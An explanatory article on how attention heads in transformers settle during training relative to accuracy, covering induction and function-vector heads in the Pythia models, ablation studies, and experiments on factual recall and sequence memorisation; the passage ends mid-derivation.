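# Why attention heads can settle long before a transformer's accuracy stops improving

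## Attention heads, accuracy and how each is tracked through training

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights over many thousands of small steps, each meant to make the correct next tokens in a batch of text slightly more probable. Components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. Researchers can measure which positions a head draws on at different points in training.

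In several studies, some heads stabilized early while the model's accuracy on related tasks kept rising for thousands more steps. In others, attention and accuracy rose together, or accuracy levelled off first while the components behind it kept changing. Early settling has therefore been shown only for particular heads, measures and tasks. Comparing these results requires knowing what a head computes, what counts as a stable head, and what an accuracy curve measures.

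### What an attention head computes

A transformer holds a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position, and each layer adds to that vector in turn. A standard layer has a set of attention heads that run in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions.

A head starts by multiplying the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query at position $i$ encodes what would be useful there, and the key at position $j$ encodes what position $j$ has to offer. The head scores the match between the two by taking their dot product. It then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. In the notation that Barez,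 Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use for current models, with the restriction to earlier positions written out, the weight is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum stops at $i$ because a language model that predicts the next token cannot see ahead. If three visible positions have scaled scores of 4, 1 and 0, their weights come out at 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. These weights, which always sum to 1, are the head's attention pattern at that position. The head uses them to form a weighted average of the values, multiplies the average by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the result to the vector at position $i$.

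Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that this procedure contains two separable operations. The query and key weights, or QK circuit, determine which positions the head attends to. The value and output weights, or OV circuit, determine what information it passes on from those positions. (A "circuit" is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation.) They illustrated the separation with a thought experiment in which they run a small model without MLP blocks once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns frozen. The remaining computation is a linear function of the input tokens, and one can study it without asking how the patterns arose.

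The same work describes a head that attends to a sensible place and still promotes a wrong answer. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit passes on the same information from "keep" each time, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Improving where the head attends would not remove that error, so some other part of the model has to correct it.

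The readout is everything that turns attended information into an answer, namely the OV circuit, the MLP blocks and the final output layer. Attention and readout are clearly separate within a single head, but less so across a whole model. From the second layer onwards, queries and keys depend on what earlier layers have written into the vectors, so a head's attention pattern can change during training even if its own query and key weights don't.

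### Induction heads and the induction score

Researchers have followed induction heads through training more closely than any other type of head. In a sequence of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B, the token that followed the first A, and makes B more probable as the next token. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more probable.

In the small models where Elhage and colleagues first described it, the mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position holding B also records that A came before it. The later head, called the induction head, matches the current token A against those records. A single head cannot do this, because its score for B depends only on the two positions it compares, and without the earlier head, B's position contains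 no information about A.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model cannot rely on familiar phrases. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching, a property of the QK circuit) and raise that token's probability (copying, a property of the OV circuit).

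Studies of training mostly track the first property. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$, append a second copy $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and add up the attention that each token in the second copy gives to the successor of its twin in the first:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

Here $a(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ is the head's attention weight from token $r'_i$ to token $r_{i+1}$. The induction score is $S$ averaged over 1,000 random sequences and divided by the total attention, so it lies between 0 and 1.

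The formula does not include the model's output, so a head can score highly and contribute little to copying. Olsson and colleagues found a head close to this in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It helps with translation, and it scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Another head in the same model, which repeats text literally, scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the translation head's output before it affects the prediction. If so, much of the readout for this head happens outside it, where the induction score does not measure changes.

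### Checkpoints and public model suites

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one training step. To see when a head forms, researchers need checkpoints from before, during and after its formation. Developers routinely save checkpoints but have seldom published many of them. Olsson and colleagues studied models trained at the AI company Anthropic, and had 200 checkpoints for each of twelve small models but only 14 or 15 for each of six larger ones.

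*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) opened this kind of work to outside researchers by releasing 16 language models, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and 154 checkpoints for each. The checkpoints were saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 until training ended at step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, for a total of about 300 billion. Models trained on the same version of the dataset were given it in the same order, and a published tool reconstructs every batch, so a researcher who finds a change between two checkpoints can look up the text the model was trained on in between.

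If attention and accuracy both change between two neighbouring checkpoints, the Pythia suite cannot show which changed first. It can show the order when the changes are many thousands of steps apart. A thousand steps is 2.1 billion tokens. Induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the same range in Pythia's training contains only one checkpoint, at step 2,000.

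A single training run may also be unrepresentative. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding nine runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with different random starting weights and differently composed batches. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies how attention heads come to help with ambiguous words by examining all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. The extra runs can be used to test whether a result depends on the random seed.

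The Allen Institute for AI has also released training checkpoints for larger models. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, taken every 1,000 steps, and tools for inspecting the data seen at each step. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which they trained on more than 5 trillion tokens. Researchers can use these checkpoints to test whether findings from small Pythia models hold for larger ones, but they still have to repeat the measurements.

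### Three meanings of "stabilised"

A researcher may report from a series of checkpoints that a circuit has stabilised by some step. This can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

Settling may mean that a head's score has stopped rising. A flat induction score shows that the head's attention on random repeated tokens has levelled off, perhaps only because the softmax already puts nearly all the weight on one token. The score doesn't measure attention on ordinary text, and the OV circuit may still be changing.

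Alternatively, the number of heads of a given type across the model may have become constant. Individual heads can still change, since the count stays the same if three induction heads fade and three others form. Yin and Steinhardt select the top 2 per cent of heads by score, which is a reasonable way to choose heads for an experiment. In a Pythia model with 1,024 heads, however, this rule would select about 20 at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. A constant count is therefore informative only if the researcher counts the heads that score above a fixed threshold.

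In the most demanding sense, attention heads have settled when the same heads keep doing the same work. Showing this requires more than scores. Researchers need an intervention such as ablation, in which they remove a head's contribution or replace it with an average, then measure how much performance drops. They would have to repeat the test at several checkpoints because heads can change roles. Yin and Steinhardt report that some heads begin with high induction scores and later become function-vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task shown by the examples in a prompt. Ablation can also miss a head's role when another head does the same job, because removing only one of them may not reduce performance.

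### Accuracy, probability and loss

The model's measured performance also depends on the choice of measure. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's preferred answer is correct, so a near miss counts the same as any other error. The probability that the model assigns to the correct answer is a finer measure. The usual training loss is derived from this probability. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens.

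Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a test item a probability of 0.02 early in training and 0.30 later, when it gives a wrong answer 0.35. The loss on that item has fallen from 3.91 to 1.20 (using natural logarithms), but the item still counts as wrong. If the probabilities then shift slightly, to 0.40 for the correct answer and 0.30 for the wrong one, the loss falls only to 0.92, but the item now counts as correct. If the probability of the correct answer later rises from 0.40 to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.05, but accuracy on the item does not change.

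If a model starts answering many items correctly at about the same time, accuracy can jump even though the model is improving steadily. Some researchers have argued that sudden gains in ability are artefacts of this kind. In their survey, Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some reported cases but not all, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures, in the losses on single examples and inside the models. Small models often score no better than chance on benchmarks, so Ettinger and colleagues use bits-per-byte when they compare training data at small scale. This measure is the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, and it can reveal progress before accuracy rises above chance.

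Averages also hide changes. Olsson and colleagues note that a model's acquisition of arithmetic, for example, would barely show on a loss curve averaged over all kinds of text. Models with the same accuracy can also get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed on two science question sets. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there, even though accuracy was generally consistent across seeds.

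### How accuracy can rise over a fixed attention pattern

Suppose a task requires a model to find one relevant token in its input and then produce the answer associated with it. One head does the finding, and it attends to the right token on 95 per cent of test items. Suppose also that the model never answers correctly by luck. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.95 \times s$$

where $s$ is the share of the correctly attended items that the readout handles correctly. If $s$ is 10 per cent, accuracy is 9.5 per cent. If further training raises $s$ to 90 per cent, accuracy reaches 85.5 per cent. The attention pattern is the same at both points, and an observer who tracked only the head would have recorded no change over the whole of the improvement.

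Conversely, while $s$ is still 10 per cent, improving attention from 50 to 95 per cent of items raises accuracy only from 5 to 9.5 per cent. Most of the head's development would then barely show on an accuracy curve, and the model would appear to learn the task only when the readout later grew.

On a multiple-choice test with four options, the accuracy of a model that guesses whenever attention or readout fails would rise from about 32 to 89 per cent over the same change in $s$, which is a smaller rise than in the example. An average attention weight of 0.95 could also mean either that the head finds the right token on 95 per cent of items or that it places 95 per cent of its attention correctly every time. More importantly, the example assumes that $s$ starts low and grows after the head has settled. For plain copying, the readout may have so little to learn that no visible gap opens between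 the head settling and accuracy levelling off. The arithmetic shows that accuracy can keep rising after attention settles, but only experiments on actual checkpoints can show whether this happens.

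## Induction heads and few-shot learning in the Pythia models

In the Pythia models, induction heads form within about the first 1 per cent of training, and their scores then level off. Accuracy on tasks that the model has to infer from examples in its prompt keeps rising until training ends. Ablations of the finished models suggest that this skill depends mainly on a different kind of head, which gains strength later, so the induction heads may not be a case of heads settling long before the skill they support.

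### A narrow window early in training

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers measure it in two different ways. Some test few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model has to complete a new one. Others compare the loss at early and late positions in long texts, because a model that uses context well should predict late tokens better than early ones.

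Olsson and colleagues chose to compare losses. For each model they took the average loss at the 50th and the 500th token. Yin and Steinhardt later called the gap between them the token-loss difference and wrote it so that higher values are better:

$$\Delta L = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

In Olsson and colleagues' models, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed between the same two points in training, and the training loss showed a visible bump during that period.

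Some of the evidence goes beyond this timing. One-layer models, which cannot build the usual two-head mechanism, never gained much from context. Olsson and colleagues then let each key mix in the key of the previous token, so that a single layer could perform induction. With this change, one-layer models improved, and two-layer models improved earlier than before. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference.

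They had no ablations for their larger models, which have up to 13 billion parameters. They also warned that their case was stronger for the window than for the end of training, since a lot could change inside a model while the token-loss difference stayed constant.

### How researchers identify function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt asked which heads few-shot learning depends on. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia suite, four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, and Meta's Llama 2. Their 45 tasks included giving antonyms, translating single words, naming a country's capital and picking the animal out of a list. Each prompt contained ten solved examples followed by a new item.

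The two candidates were induction heads and a type of head that Eric Todd and colleagues had described in 2024. To complete "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model has to infer that the task is to give opposites. Todd's group found that the outputs of certain heads carry a compact encoding of the task, which they called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task without useful examples in the prompt.

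To find these function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt first average a head's output over many intact prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might begin "hot: short, tall: cold" and no longer shows what the task is. Finally, they run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with the average from the intact prompts, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises:

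$$S_{FV} = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ the correct answer, $a$ the head's output and $\bar{a}$ its average over intact prompts. If the probability of "late" rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. The head's function-vector score is the mean of these scores over 100 prompts for each task and all the tasks used for scoring.

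As a check, they added up the average outputs of the top 2 per cent of heads and inserted the sum about a third of the way up the model. In every model except Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

The label "function-vector head" may cover more than one kind of head. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides candidate heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers", and a single average score could hide such a division.

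### Ablation "with exclusion"

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2 per cent of heads on each score. Seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But the two scores are related. In most models, the top function-vector heads fall at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads rank about as high for function vectors.

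This correlation makes ablation results harder to interpret. In a model with 1,024 heads, removing the top 10 per cent by induction score removes about 100 heads, some of which will also encode tasks. If few-shot accuracy then falls, the experiment cannot show whether the loss of induction or the loss of task encoding caused the drop.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2 per cent by function-vector score, and when they removed function-vector heads, they spared the top 2 per cent by induction score. Each time, they removed 1 to 20 per cent of the model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They scored heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others.

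Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. With exclusion, this difference almost disappeared in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the contrast between the two types of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, their effects were similar. Much of the earlier evidence for induction heads came from small models, which may be one reason why earlier studies considered these heads more important.

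### What happened during training

Yin and Steinhardt measured induction scores, function-vector scores and few-shot accuracy at 8 checkpoints of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their average score rose sharply, then levelled off or dipped slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, about 11 per cent of the way through training, and strengthened gradually until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction scores but continued to rise until the end.

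Together with the ablations, these curves suggest why accuracy can keep improving long after induction heads have formed. The later gains seem to depend mainly on function-vector heads, which were still developing. Someone tracking only the induction score would have been following heads that the finished model hardly needs for few-shot tasks. In the arithmetic example, by contrast, the same head remains essential throughout, and its attention pattern stays fixed while the readout improves.

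Few-shot accuracy was already rising before function-vector heads appeared, though, so those heads do not explain the whole curve. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads account for some of the initial rise and function-vector heads for the later improvement. That is plausible, but they ablated heads only in fully trained models, so their results don't show which heads few-shot accuracy depended on earlier in training, for example at step 5,000.

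The times at which the two types of head appear are also hard to compare, because the induction score measures only attention, whereas the function-vector score measures a change in the probability of the right answer and so also depends on the rest of the model. If a model has not yet learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, even a perfect encoding of "name the capital" would do little to make "Cairo" more probable, and the head that supplied it would get a low score. Some of the rise in the function-vector score after step 16,000 could therefore come from improvements in the rest of the model, with little change in the heads.

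With only 8 checkpoints, the dates are also approximate, and the flat average may hide individual induction heads replacing one another.

### How the choice of measure creates or removes the gap

When behaviour is measured by the token-loss difference, there is almost no gap between induction heads settling and behaviour levelling off. In Olsson and colleagues' models, this difference rose while induction heads were forming and was flat afterwards. Few-shot accuracy in the Pythia models, however, kept improving for more than 100,000 steps after the induction score levelled off.

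Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show the same split. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy.

A model can keep improving while its token-loss difference stays constant. If the loss at token 50 falls from 3.0 to 2.6 while the loss at token 500 falls from 2.6 to 2.2, the model has improved at both positions, but the difference is still 0.4. Similarly, Olsson and colleagues found that after the early window, their two-layer models and their 13-billion-parameter model had roughly the same token-loss difference, even though the large model predicted tokens better at every position. The large model gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, so that advantage lowers the loss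 at tokens 50 and 500 by about the same amount and cancels out in the difference.

Copying accuracy is a third possible measure. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models and tested them on repeated random tokens. The attention score and copying accuracy both rose abruptly, with accuracy only slightly behind. At least part of this delay arises because near misses don't count toward accuracy, since the average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the attention score.

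### Do induction heads become function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt followed individual heads through training and found that many of the eventual function-vector heads started with high induction scores. Later, their induction scores fell and their function-vector scores rose. None of the heads that ended training as strong induction heads had developed from function-vector heads, since their function-vector scores were low throughout.

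They offer two conjectures. One, which they label C1, is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. Under C1, the model first learns a simple matching mechanism, which helps it learn a more effective one, and some heads then switch to the new mechanism. This fits the order of events within individual heads. It also fits the later appearance of function-vector heads in slightly deeper layers, as one would expect of a more complex computation. Removing pure induction heads from a fully trained model has little effect, which fits too, since the better mechanism would have taken over by then. But some function-vector heads have low induction scores at every checkpoint, and C1 does not explain where they come from.

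Their alternative, C2, is that a function-vector head combines induction with some other mechanism. A head that seems to switch would then be performing several functions at once, and its induction score would fall because its attention is divided among them. This would explain why induction and function-vector scores are correlated. The main objection to C2 is that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. If the function depended on the combination, removing those heads should have a smaller effect.

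Neither conjecture is well established. The one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it might seem, because induction scores rise at around step 1,000 and function-vector scores only at around step 16,000. A head that scores highly on both at some point is therefore likely to show induction first, whatever the causal relation. The induction score is measured only on random repeated tokens, so a falling score could mean either that the head has abandoned induction or that it has added something to it.

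Yin and Steinhardt note that one could test C1 by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop. They did not intervene in training.

### Training a model with less incentive to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to that test. They trained two one-billion-parameter models with the Pythia settings for 19,900 steps. They trained one normally and the other with HAPAX, a method that omits from the loss every token the model could predict by finding an earlier copy of the same pair of tokens. The omitted tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the data. The model still read them but was not trained to predict them.

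The intervention greatly weakened copying. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7 per cent accuracy and the HAPAX model with 13.3 per cent. Şahin and colleagues also trained a control model, leaving out the same number of tokens at random. It reached 93.5 per cent, so the reduced training signal alone does not explain the drop. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 80 per cent at some point in training. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, and its score rose gradually.

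Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a capital or translating a word. At the end of training, average accuracy was 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model and 19.5 per cent for the HAPAX model. In some of these tasks, the correct answer also appears among the examples, so a model can score by copying it. When they excluded such prompts, the HAPAX model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. On the remaining prompts, the two models began to improve at similar points in training. Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model, and its few-shot performance still depended on them.

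This is evidence against a strong form of C1, in which the sudden formation of many induction heads has to come first. A weaker form is still possible, because HAPAX reduced induction without eliminating it, and a little induction may be enough to start from. The main comparison also used one run of each kind, although two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

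The same experiment suggests that the early jump in the token-loss difference comes mostly from copying. The difference jumped early in the ordinary model, as in Olsson and colleagues' work, but got worse over training in the HAPAX model. When Şahin and colleagues measured it only at positions where copying could not help, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model too, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable.

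Attention-based scores could mislead in this experiment too. Of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the HAPAX model, six made the attended token less probable, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model. The QK circuits in those six heads produced the attention pattern that the score measures, but their OV circuits lowered the attended token's probability.

Şahin and colleagues also found a trace of induction in untrained heads. They took an early layer's output, which carries information about each previous token, from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the same model at its random starting point. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the top five at the end of training. The effect is small, but attention moved towards induction while the heads' own weights stayed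 the same.

### What the date of their appearance reveals

Since induction heads appear so abruptly, one might treat their arrival as a sign that a model has reached some level of capability. The work of Aoyama and colleagues suggests that it mostly reflects how the developers set up training. They identified the step at which the induction score begins its sharp rise in 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, including six from the Pythia suite. Two settings predicted that step well: the batch size $B$, which is the number of sequences the model sees per step, and the context size $C$, which is the length of each sequence in tokens:

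$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

The correlation between the predicted and observed number of training tokens was 0.986. Including model size did not significantly improve the prediction ($p = 0.966$). How often pairs of tokens recurred in the training text affected how steeply the score rose and how high it went, but had no significant effect on when the rise began.

Pythia trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's date of around step 1,000, because the formula gives the start of the rise and their checkpoints are sparse. The formula also implies that the 70-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models should begin to form induction heads at the same step, although their final abilities differ greatly.

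The formula may not apply to every training setup. Olsson and colleagues' small models saw about a million tokens per step. If each sequence filled their context window of 8,192 tokens, the formula predicts that the rise would start at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before the range they reported. Their sequences were longer than any used to fit the formula, and their learning rate increased until 1.5 billion tokens, so the discrepancy may come from settings that the formula leaves out.

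Earlier formation of induction heads does not reliably lead to a better model either. Aoyama and colleagues trained a series of small models on a billion tokens each and varied only the batch size. With larger batches, the heads formed after fewer training steps. The final loss improved up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse, even though the heads formed no later.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to encourage induction directly by mixing short sequences of random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. They kept the amount of computation equal. Induction activity increased, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. On tasks similar to those of Todd and colleagues, the model trained only on natural text outperformed the other billion-parameter models.

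Their ablations partly contrast with Yin and Steinhardt's. Removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer reduced few-shot performance more than removing random heads, and the relative loss was largest in models trained only on natural text. Heads with high induction scores also tend to have fairly high function-vector scores, so this does not necessarily contradict the results with exclusion. The ablations do show that heads selected by their induction score can matter, and that more induction activity does not make a model depend more on induction.

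### Models that reuse their layers

Most of these results come from models that developers trained at full depth from the start. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard model of this kind with two alternatives. A grown model starts with few layers, and developers periodically duplicate some of them during training. The copies then learn separately. A looped model applies the same block of layers more than once each time it processes a text. In the main comparison, the standard model had 3 billion parameters, and all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

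Function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads. Kapl and colleagues also repeated the ablations with exclusion. In all three models, they again found that removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads damaged the token-loss difference more. This extends Yin and Steinhardt's result to newer models and different training data.

The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads did shift, however. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In these models, induction heads still matter for few-shot learning after function-vector heads have developed.

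Early attention heads also shaped a later circuit in the grown model. Kapl and colleagues traced its 12 strongest induction heads back through the duplications and found that they descended from only four heads in the original four-layer network. Two of those four already had high induction scores before the first duplication, and they accounted for ten of the final 12. Their scores dropped briefly after the early duplications and then recovered. The early attention pattern persisted because the developers copied the heads that produced it, and training then adjusted each copy separately.

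## Learning facts: attention circuits form first, then the facts are stored

To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", a language model has to bring information about the name to the end of the sentence, and it has to have stored where this person comes from. It can move the information in the same way for everyone in the training data, but it must learn each person's origin separately. In small models trained on invented biographies, useful attention patterns form before the model learns facts about any individual. In the arithmetic example, the attention pattern stayed fixed while the readout grew. Few-shot learning fitted that description rather poorly because different heads took over, but factual recall fits it better because the same routing stays in use while accuracy rises. The attention probably keeps changing, though, and the evidence from ordinary pretraining is harder to interpret.

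### Training on invented biographies

Web text teaches a model many things at once, which makes it hard to tell when the model learned a particular fact or how often that fact had appeared in the training text. In the Tübingen talk *How does data shape learning?*, Zucchet (2025) presents experiments in which he and five colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Following a design that Allen-Zhu and Li introduced in 2023, they created a population of people, gave each one attributes such as a date and place of birth, and inserted these into sentences drawn from a bank of templates for each type of attribute. One sentence might read "James Frida Zhu's life began on March 16, 2042". The main model was a GPT-style transformer with 8 layers and 44 million parameters.

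Most words in such a sentence come from the template, and a model can predict them without knowing anything about the person. Zucchet's group therefore compared the model's performance on the tokens that state an attribute with the best performance possible without knowledge of individuals. If equal numbers of people came from each of 100 cities, a model that knew only this would be right 1 per cent of the time, with a loss of 4.61. If half the people came from Shanghai, a model could be right half the time by always answering "Shanghai". Only performance above this baseline shows that the model has learned where individual people come from.

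The model learned in three phases. It first learned the overall statistics of the attributes, which brought its performance to about the baseline. Its performance then plateaued. Finally, it improved again as the model began to learn facts about individuals.

An MLP block can learn simple statistics before the attention circuit forms. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which a trigger token was followed half the time by a fixed generic token and otherwise by a token that varied between sequences. To predict the varying token, the model had to find earlier occurrences of the trigger. It learned the generic association within very few steps, mainly in an MLP block, and only then developed the attention needed to find the varying token. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's MLP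 block from the trained model, it gave the correct token a probability of about 0.98. These results are compatible with Zucchet's proposal for biographies, that the model learns the routing shared by all people before it learns the facts about each person.

### How the recall circuit works

The proposed circuit starts by assembling the name. "James" or "Zhu" alone may belong to many people, so the model has to combine the tokens before it can retrieve facts about a specific person. When it processes "Zhu", heads in early layers attend to "James" and "Frida" and copy information about them to the position of "Zhu", so that the vector there represents the whole name.

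MLP blocks in the middle layers take this vector as input and act as an associative memory. They add what the model has stored about the person, including all the attributes, not just the one needed to complete the sentence. Later in the sentence, at "of", heads in the final layers attend back to "Zhu" and extract the birthplace, which the model then predicts as the next token.

Researchers can measure both uses of attention. When the model combines the tokens of a name, it attends strongly to the other name tokens while processing the last one. When it extracts an attribute, it attends strongly to the last token of the name while predicting the attribute's first token. Neither pattern depends on whether the answer is Shanghai or Lima, and both would also work for a person who was not in the training data.

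Once attention circuits route names to the associative memory, unfamiliar names reach it too, and it returns something whether or not it has stored facts about that person. This may be why Zucchet's models began to give overconfident wrong answers about unknown people at the same time as they acquired knowledge.

Pretrained models seem to divide the work similarly. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) relates its results to a mechanism that Mor Geva and colleagues described, in which lower MLP layers build a representation of the subject that encodes many of its attributes, and attention heads in the middle and deeper layers extract the relevant attribute.

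### Imposing a reference model's attention

One could test the proposed order by plotting attention to the name and recall over training. If attention rose during the plateau and recall rose afterwards, the curves would fit the proposal but would not show that a lack of attention to the name had limited recall. Both might depend on a third change, such as better representations of the name tokens, or the visible attention pattern might be a by-product that recall does not need.

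Zucchet and his colleagues instead intervened in training. They trained a reference model normally and saved its weights at different stages, which the talk illustrates with steps 0, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. They then trained a second model, replacing its attention patterns with the reference model's patterns from one of these stages. This fixed where the second model attended, but it still had to learn what information to pass on and what to store. By repeating this with patterns from other stages, they could measure how useful the reference model's attention had become at each point.

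The patterns from step 0 serve as a control, because the untrained reference model had learned nothing about where to look. Patterns from the end of the plateau helped a new model more than patterns from its start. This difference in learning speed must come from the imposed patterns, since they are what the experimenters varied. Zucchet concludes that the reference model built an attention-based circuit during the plateau, while its recall was not improving.

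This is good evidence that routing limits recall at first, but it isn't conclusive. Zucchet says only that the circuit is "likely" the one for extraction. Attention patterns in late layers also depend on earlier layers, including their MLP blocks, so the new model benefits from more than the reference model's query and key weights. And if both models learn about the same people, the reference model's patterns could in principle partly reflect facts it has already stored.

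### Freezing attention and storing new sequences

A related experiment by Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), reported in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, largely removes the last two worries. They trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The bits follow no rule, so a model can predict them only by recognising the sequence from its beginning and recalling how it continues. Some sequences appeared much more often than others, in proportion to 1 divided by their rank. They counted a sequence as memorised when the model predicted its bits with 90 per cent average accuracy.

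Their simplest models had one attention layer followed by an MLP. Every 50 training steps they copied the current model, froze the copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on new, random sequences for up to 1,000 steps. Copies taken later in training learned these sequences better, especially in larger models. The improvement must have come from something useful for memorising sequences in general, because the attention could not already have stored anything about the new sequences and had no earlier MLP blocks to rely on.

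As a control, Nguyen and colleagues trained models with their attention weights fixed at zero. These models failed to learn the training sequences, and copies of them improved little or not at all on new sequences, however long the training had lasted.

The trained heads tended to attend to the same positions whatever the sequence. A linear classifier could use their combined output to identify which of 1,000 new sequences the model was reading, with over 80 per cent accuracy early in training and higher accuracy later. The same kind of classifier using the MLP's output stayed well below 50 per cent and got worse, presumably because the MLP was turning information about the sequence into a prediction of the next bit.

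Nguyen and colleagues also trained models for 40,000 steps, replaced all the sequences with new ones, and trained for another 40,000. Accuracy fell to chance at the switch but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, and the largest one-layer model memorised some sequences after training on them once. By the end, the models had forgotten the first set. When the researchers put the old MLP weights back and kept the new attention weights, accuracy on the first set rose above chance without any retraining. The old MLP weights therefore still held information about those sequences, and the new attention weights could use some of it.

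The gain in speed can be estimated from the number of times a model had to see a sequence before memorising it. This number, $n_k$ for the sequence of rank $k$, fell as $k^{-\alpha}$. A sequence of rank $k$ appears with probability proportional to $1/k$, so the training step at which the model memorises it grows as

$$\tau_k \sim \frac{n_k}{1/k} \sim k^{1-\alpha}$$

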